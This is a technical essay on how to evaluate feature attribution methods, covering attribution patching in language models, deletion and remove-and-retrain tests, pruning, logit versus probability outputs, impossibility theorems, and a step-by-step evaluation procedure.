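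The slope of 0.531 does not show that the estimates are generally too large. A least-squares slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation is √0.27 = 0.52, so the ratio is 0.531/0.52, or about 1.02, which means the estimates and the real effects are spread out almost equally. The slope is close to one half because the points are scattered. Swapping the axes would give a slope of about 0.51, which by the same reasoning would suggest that the estimates are too small. The paper does show a real overestimate for one connection, where the effect levels off as the activation moves toward its replacement.

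Zhang and Wang measured how the median relative error in Pythia-410M, a small language model, depends on which part of the network they replace.

| Part replaced | First-order error (%) | Error with second-order term (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Output of an attention head | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Neuron, after its activation function | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 35.2 | 11.7 |
| Residual stream | 45.4 | 13.6 |

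An attention head moves information between tokens. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output, so replacing it changes far more of the model's state than replacing one head does. The larger error for the residual stream is therefore consistent with the first-order analysis.

Replacing a neuron's input has the same effect on the rest of the network as replacing its output with the corresponding value, so the gap between 35.2% and 4.3% in the two neuron rows must come almost entirely from the neuron's own activation function.

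This seems to contradict Zhang and Wang's conclusion that the error comes mainly from the network downstream. They base that conclusion partly on the failure, described earlier, of corrections that use a component's own curvature. For a neuron, the correction was ½f″δ², where f″ is the curvature of its activation function and δ is the change in its input. But by the chain rule, the activation function contributes f″ times the downstream gradient to the output's curvature, and that gradient differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron. Their correction, as written, omits the gradient, so it could fail badly even if the activation function caused all of the error.

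Zhang and Wang also set attention heads to zero, which is deletion in the strict sense. The median first-order error was 13.2% for GPT-2 on a task about names, 9.4% for Pythia-410M on the same task and 19.2% for Gemma-2-2B on a task about facts. Adding the second-order term cut these errors to 2.2%, 4.7% and 4.1%. This suggests that, for a typical head, curvature accounts for about half of the error in Pythia-410M and most of it in the other two models.

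### The most important heads

The effects of the most important heads are harder to estimate. In the names task, a model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". In the facts task, it completes a factual statement. The table gives the average error of the first-order estimate for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. It also gives the share of those five heads that are in the top five by the estimate.

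| Model and task | First-order error | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps | True top five found by first-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 87% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 82% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 47% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 31% |

Integrating the gradient removed most of the error for GPT-2 but very little of it for Pythia-410M on facts. Zhang and Wang integrated along a path that changes one head and leaves everything else fixed. The integral along that path equals the measured effect exactly, so a smooth model's error should shrink toward zero as the number of steps grows. It is therefore puzzling that the error for Pythia-410M on the names task was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35.

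Curvature can't explain an error that stays the same when the steps get finer. Something else probably differed between the estimate and the measurement, such as the exact change made to the activation. If so, only about 11 of the 52 percentage points for Gemma-2-2B on facts come from the first-order approximation, compared with about 15 of the 18 for GPT-2. The facts rows may therefore make the first-order estimate look worse than it is.

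For Pythia-410M on names, the change is too large for even a second-order expansion. A single second-order correction raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%. Splitting the change into five steps reduced the error to 18.0%.

### Saturation and cancellation

The gradient can be near zero even for an important component, just as it can for an important input feature. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) addresses this in attribution patching by averaging gradients at points between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also describes this remedy.

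Gradients most clearly fail to predict the effect of a change when researchers measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as they often do. This divergence is zero when the model's new probabilities match the old ones and positive otherwise, so the unmodified model is at the minimum, where the gradient is zero. Every first-order effect is therefore zero, although replacing almost any useful component raises the divergence. Averaging gradients over intermediate inputs avoids the problem because those gradients aren't zero.

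Because all the components move together in this average, it includes interactions with components that the tester would leave alone. Integrated gradients makes the same error on inputs. Zhang and Wang avoid it by integrating separately for each head, but that takes thousands of backward passes per prompt in a large model.

*AtP* (2024) identifies two kinds of components that attribution patching tends to miss. One kind affects saturated attention. If a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, a tiny change in the attention scores makes no difference, but a full replacement can shift the attention to other tokens. To fix this, the method recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network.

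The other kind has large positive and negative effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 through one route and lowers it by 9 through another, for a total of 1. Overestimating the negative effect by 10% gives a total of 0.1, and the component looks irrelevant. *AtP* addresses this by randomly dropping parts of the gradient calculation, so the two effects no longer cancel every time. Even without these fixes, attribution patching clearly outperformed the other approximations tested in the paper.

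### Pruning

Pruning shrinks a network by removing weights or whole units that matter little. Taylor-based methods estimate how setting a weight to zero affects the training loss by multiplying the weight by its gradient.

This estimate has the same problem as the divergence when applied directly to a fully trained network. Training drives the average gradient of the loss toward zero, so the average first-order effect of deleting any weight is also close to zero. For example, if the loss is (w − 2)² and the weight is at its best value of 2, the gradient is zero, but deleting the weight raises the loss by 4. The second-order term, ½ · 2 · 2² = 4, matches this increase exactly.

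One way around this is to compute the first-order effects on separate batches of data, then average their squares or absolute values. A weight with effects of 3 and −3 on two batches then gets a high score instead of zero. This average measures how strongly the loss responds to the weight, but it no longer predicts whether deletion would raise or lower the loss.

Pruning also differs from a deletion test in that it removes the lowest-scoring components, so the damage comes from important components that score low because the gradient is flat. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring features first and can succeed even if the method misses a few important ones.

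### Ranking and magnitude

A first-order estimate can be far off on the size of effects and still rank components well. Zhang and Wang report Kendall rank correlations between estimated and measured effects of 0.35 for Pythia-410M and 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on facts. Ignoring ties, the estimate puts about 68% of pairs of heads in the right order in the first case and 86% in the second. The 0.72 comes from the task where the top five heads had an average error of 51.7%.

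An estimate can rank heads well overall and still misrank the most important ones. On that task, the estimate found only 47% of the true top five heads, although choosing five of the model's 208 heads at random would find about 2%. In GPT-2, one head that helps the model detect a repeated name ranked seventh by its measured effect but 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. A deletion test that used this ranking would delete the head much too late.

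*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that a few components account for most of the error, which helps explain why rankings hold up despite the errors. In a small demonstration on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error. The paper also reports how many of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B must be measured exactly, starting with the largest estimates, to bring the total error down to 1% of the total effect. It took 32 neurons for a task on matching verbs to subjects, 2,416 for the names task and 5,664 for the facts task.

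On a single prompt, many components' errors also have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured a small sample of neurons and added the sample's median error to every estimate they hadn't checked. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time for more exact measurements. Adding one constant to every score leaves rankings and covariances unchanged, so an error shared by all the components matters only for predicting the size of a drop.

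Scattered errors do matter, and the correlation of 0.52 between estimated and measured effects gives an idea of how much. A perfect attribution for single deletions would equal the measured effects, so its correlation with the first-order effects would also be 0.52. For an attribution whose correlation with the measured effects is r, the correlation with the first-order effects can lie anywhere between

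0.52r − 0.85√(1 − r²) and 0.52r + 0.85√(1 − r²)

where 0.85 is √(1 − 0.27). The lower limit is positive only if r is above 0.85. In a network like this one, an attribution could have a correlation of 0.8 with the true effects of deletion and still have none with displacement times gradient.

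## What agreement with the gradient does and does not show

A low correlation with displacement times gradient is weak evidence against an attribution if the tester deletes features completely. The output may have flattened near the input, or two features may each make up for the loss of the other. In either case, an attribution that predicts the drops correctly must differ from the gradient. A high correlation can also mislead, because when deletions are small it guarantees success in the test, yet the attribution, the gradient and the drops can all match on inputs that never occur.

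### Passing by construction

Suppose a tester evaluates displacement times gradient as an attribution method by moving each feature only a tiny part of the way to its replacement value. If the moves are small enough, the method will get the best possible score, because it ranks features by the same first-order effects that determine the drop. This is true of any differentiable model with unequal effects, including an untrained network with random weights. The score therefore isn't evidence that the method is good, and a tester who compares methods this way will always pick this one.

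Other methods also have tests they can't fail. Occlusion always predicts the effect of deleting a single feature perfectly, and integrated gradients scores always add up to the total drop in the model's output.

However, testers normally delete features completely, and differentiability guarantees nothing about a change that large. In the earlier example, f = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + 0.1x₃ at (1, 1, 1), x₁ and x₂ are redundant and x₃ is minor. Only x₃ has a first-order effect, so a tester who uses the gradient to choose two features deletes x₃ and one of the others. The table compares this choice with deleting the redundant pair when the tester moves both chosen features part of the way to zero.

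| Fraction of the way | Drop, x₃ and x₁ | Drop, x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The gradient's ranking is best up to a tenth of the way to full deletion and worse after that, so a test with full deletions would expose the error. If the gradient passes such a test, the model is close enough to linear over the full distance for the ranking to hold.

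The correlation is more informative for scores that don't come from the gradient, such as those that EXCAP learns along with its predictions, because these scores need not agree with c.

A tester can also avoid deletion. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele arrange four photographs in a grid and cut the network's connections so that the score for one photograph can't depend on the other three. Any credit given to those three must be wrong. But the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero, so the plain gradient passes this test by construction too. The test also doesn't check how a method ranks pixels within the connected photograph.

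### Inputs that never occur

A photograph with most of its pixels blanked out is unlike anything in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average color. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

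*AttributionLab* (2023) uses networks designed so that the important features are known. When the tester replaced pixels with values absent from the training data, deletion-style tests no longer ranked attribution methods reliably. Picard and colleagues found that, among the usual replacement values, those that remove information faster also produce images less like the training data. The problem is milder for deletion than for insertion. In their experiments, 80% of the deletion score came from images that still resembled the training data.

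The gradient can have the same problem, even though the tester computes it at a real input. Suppose two features are always equal in real data, such as temperature readings from two identical sensors. The three models below then give the same output on every real input. The table shows what happens at (1, 1), with zero as the replacement value.

| Model | Output | Gradient | Drop, x₁ deleted | Drop, x₂ deleted | Drop, both deleted |
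|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 102x₁ − 100x₂ | 2 | (102, −100) | 102 | −100 | 2 |

For the third model, scores of (102, −100) match the gradient and the single-feature drops perfectly. But the scores, gradient and drops all describe what the model does when the sensors disagree, and the sensors never disagree. Even a tiny change to one sensor alone creates an impossible input, so the training data can't determine the gradient. The data do determine the drop from deleting both features, because (0, 0) can occur, and the models agree on that drop.

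The scores correctly describe the third model as a mathematical function. They are useful to someone worried about tampering, because they show that a single faulty sensor can swing the output by 100. But they explain very little about why the model gave its answer on ordinary data.

### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They deleted the top-scored pixels from every training and test image, trained new networks on the result and measured their accuracy. They tested 18 attribution methods this way on three photo collections, with five networks for each setting. The gradient and integrated gradients did no better than a random ordering. VarGrad, which scores a pixel by how much its gradient varies over noisy copies of the image, did far better, as did a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them.

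These results provide little evidence about whether the gradient predicts the effect of deletion, because retraining replaces the model that the attribution was meant to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their toy example shows how much it matters. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer, and fitted a least-squares model. When they deleted the 12 uninformative features first, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewarded a bad ranking.

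But all 16 features contained the same random noise. A least-squares model can use the uninformative features to cancel the noise in the informative ones, so it will generally give the uninformative features substantial weights, and deleting them damages the model. The ordinary deletion test was therefore right about which features the model used, even though ROAR was right about which ones were informative in the data.

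Retraining can also make a correct attribution look wrong. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a model that relies on one feature when another would work equally well. If the tester deletes the first feature and retrains, the new model uses the other and is just as accurate, so the tester would conclude that the deleted feature had never mattered.

The shape of the deleted region also matters. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the attribution maps before running ROAR. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons. On photographs of birds, deleting a random half of the pixels left accuracy after retraining at 71%, while deleting a random rectangle of the same area reduced it to 28%. Scattered pixels are easy to fill in from their neighbors. The effect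 of shape may explain part of the success of VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad, which Hooker and colleagues noticed tended to remove whole objects.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced ROAD, a variant designed to reduce this kind of confounding. Blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

### Rules for replacement inputs

Another approach keeps the model and restricts the inputs. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, do this for systems that classify network traffic as normal or malicious. Traffic records must satisfy strict rules. For example, the longest packet can't be shorter than the average packet, and TCP-only flags must be zero for other protocols. Replacing one entry with its dataset average can easily break such a rule.

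They prove that if an attribution method queries a model only on inputs that obey the rules, then any two models that return the same information on those inputs get the same attribution. The proof also covers tests such as deletion. If even one query breaks a rule and its answer affects the attribution or test score, two models that agree on every valid input can get different attributions or scores.

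For gradient methods, "the same information" includes the gradients. In the sensor example, 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ have equal outputs on every valid input but different gradients, so the theorem doesn't guarantee them the same attribution. A gradient-based attribution can therefore depend on more than the model's outputs on valid inputs, even if the method avoids invalid ones.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues also compared standard LIME with a version that repairs its samples to fit the rules, on 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. They measured faithfulness by correlating scores with the effects of replacing top features with their averages. The correlation changed sign in 5 of the 12 cases, including all four that used a neural network. For those four, the average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07.

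The lower figure doesn't show that the repaired version is worse. El-Mahmoud and colleagues didn't measure how often the replacements in the faithfulness test broke the rules. Standard LIME may have agreed better with the test partly because both used invalid records. The repaired version also drew its samples differently, so the rules may not account for the whole change. A record can also satisfy every rule and still never occur in practice.

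### Logits and probabilities

A classifier usually computes one number for each category, called a logit, and converts the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by exp(g(x)), so no probability changes for any input. But each logit's gradient changes by the gradient of g. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that a logit's gradient can therefore be almost anything without affecting the classifier's decisions.

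For example, let the logits for "cat" and "dog" be 2x₁ and 0 at (1, 1), and add 5x₂ to both.

| Output | Gradient before | Gradient after | Drop from deleting x₂, before | Drop from deleting x₂, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit for "cat" | (2, 0) | (2, 5) | 0 | 5 |
| Probability of "cat" | (0.21, 0) | (0.21, 0) | 0 | 0 |

After the change, an attribution that ranks x₂ first agrees with the logit's gradient and passes a deletion test on the logit, even though x₂ does not affect whether the model answers "cat" or "dog".

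This could happen in ordinary networks, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and so doesn't constrain a term added equally to every logit. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, note that two training runs could produce the same probabilities with very different logit gradients. In practice, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the measured performance of gradient-based methods varied considerably depending on whether they explained logits or probabilities.

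Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that testers measure the change in probabilities or accuracy, at least in addition to the change in logits. Lerma and Lucas also generally favor probabilities, but make an exception for methods that fail when the gradient vanishes, as it does when a probability is close to 0 or 1.

The log-odds of the category avoid both problems, because they don't change when we add g to every logit and don't flatten just because the probability is near 1. An attribution has the same correlation with c whether the output is the probability or the log-odds, since the two gradients differ only by a positive factor. But the remainder can differ greatly between the two, and so can the range of deletions for which c is useful.

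### The impossibility results

Integrated gradients and SHAP avoid some of the gradient's weaknesses by taking distant inputs into account. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show what this costs. They consider a user who sees a feature's score and wants to know how the output would respond if that feature changed by up to some amount δ. The theorem has three conditions:

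- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least some replacement values lie outside the range that the user asks about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any given way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition for piecewise linear behavior, and linear models don't meet it.

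Under these conditions, no rule for interpreting the score is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. For any two kinds of behavior near the input, a model with one kind can get the same score as a model with the other.

An example with one feature shows why. Let x = 1, with zero as the replacement value, and compare f = x with h = min(3x, 2 − x). Under completeness, the score must equal the total drop, which is 1 for both models. But increasing x from 1 raises f and lowers h, and the user can't tell from the score which model she has.

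The score of 1 is still the correct drop from deleting the feature in either model, so the theorem is no reason to avoid using integrated gradients or SHAP to predict full deletions. It shows that a share of the drop can't be used as a rate, much as the weights of a logistic regression couldn't be used as SHAP scores. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That is a different claim, because integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, which is why it applies to them.

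Bilodeau and colleagues also state that the gradient always succeeds at one such task if the changes are small enough. The user has to tell whether moving the feature by up to δ changes the model's output by more than δε or by at most half that. As written, one value of δ has to work for every differentiable model, which can't be right. A model can be flat at x and rise steeply just beyond it, so its gradient at x is zero, the same as a constant model's.

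The claim does hold if all the models are L-smooth. The absolute value of the gradient's entry for the feature is then at most ε/2 + Lδ/2 for the insensitive models and more than ε − Lδ/2 for the sensitive ones. These ranges don't overlap if δ is at most ε/(2L). The gradient's advantage over complete methods therefore depends on the same curvature limit as its success in a deletion test.

In experiments on eight datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether each method's scores could predict whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

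They advise defining the question and then querying the model directly. For ten features and a model whose output changes by no more than the distance its input moves, about 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach wouldn't work on the individual pixels of a photograph. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

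### When criteria disagree

Even with the output and the replacement value fixed, tests can disagree about which attribution is more faithful. For example, sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree about the four-feature model in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega. They also compute the infidelity of three attributions from single deletions, whereas sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend only on each attribution's top two features.

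| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is best on one measure, and any two measures rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders. The model is fairly ordinary, since restoring a deleted feature never lowers its output.

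The gradient can't determine which attribution is right for this model. The features are either present or absent, so the model has no gradient until someone defines its output for values in between. If that output is linear in each feature separately, the first-order effects are 12, 3, 2 and 1, the same as the scores with the lowest infidelity. A different smooth function through the same points would have a different gradient and could agree better with another attribution.

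Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" leaves several choices open, such as which inputs to compare and which model response counts in an explanation's favor. They think the explanation's purpose should settle these choices, and they apply this to the notices that American lenders send to people they turn down. If a notice will list four reasons, for instance, a test of the top four features is easier to justify than one that averages over the whole deletion curve.

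### A procedure for using the relation

1. **Fix the output.** For a classifier, the log-odds of the predicted category are a sensible default. Use the same output for the gradient and for the deletions.
2. **Fix the replacement value.** Check that the altered inputs obey any known rules of the data, and delete features together if they always move together. Report the choice with the results.
3. **Compute c and correlate it with the attribution.** This takes one gradient per input. If the scores were in random order, the correlation would average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). That is 0.58 for four features, so a correlation of 0.6 would mean little, and 0.003 for a photograph with 150,528 entries. Neighboring pixels tend to have similar scores, so the real threshold for a photograph is higher. Repeat this for many inputs and report the spread as well as the average.
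4. **Measure the remainder at several deletion sizes.** Vary both the number of features and how far they move, and compare each drop with the sum of the deleted features' first-order effects. In the redundancy example, if all three features move 1%, 10% and 100% of the way to zero, the remainder accounts for 9%, 50% and 91% of the drop. In a smooth model, this share should shrink toward zero with the size of the move, unless the first-order effects cancel. If it doesn't, look for a kink or a mistake in the code.
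5. **Include random controls.** Use the excess drop instead of the raw drop. For images, the control should also match the shape of the deleted regions. One way to do this is to use the attribution map of a different photograph.
6. **Interpret the correlation in light of the remainder.** If the remainder is small for deletions of a given size, a low correlation is good evidence that the attribution is wrong about them. If the remainder is large, rely on the measured excess drops, because a good attribution can then have a negative correlation with c, as in the redundancy example.
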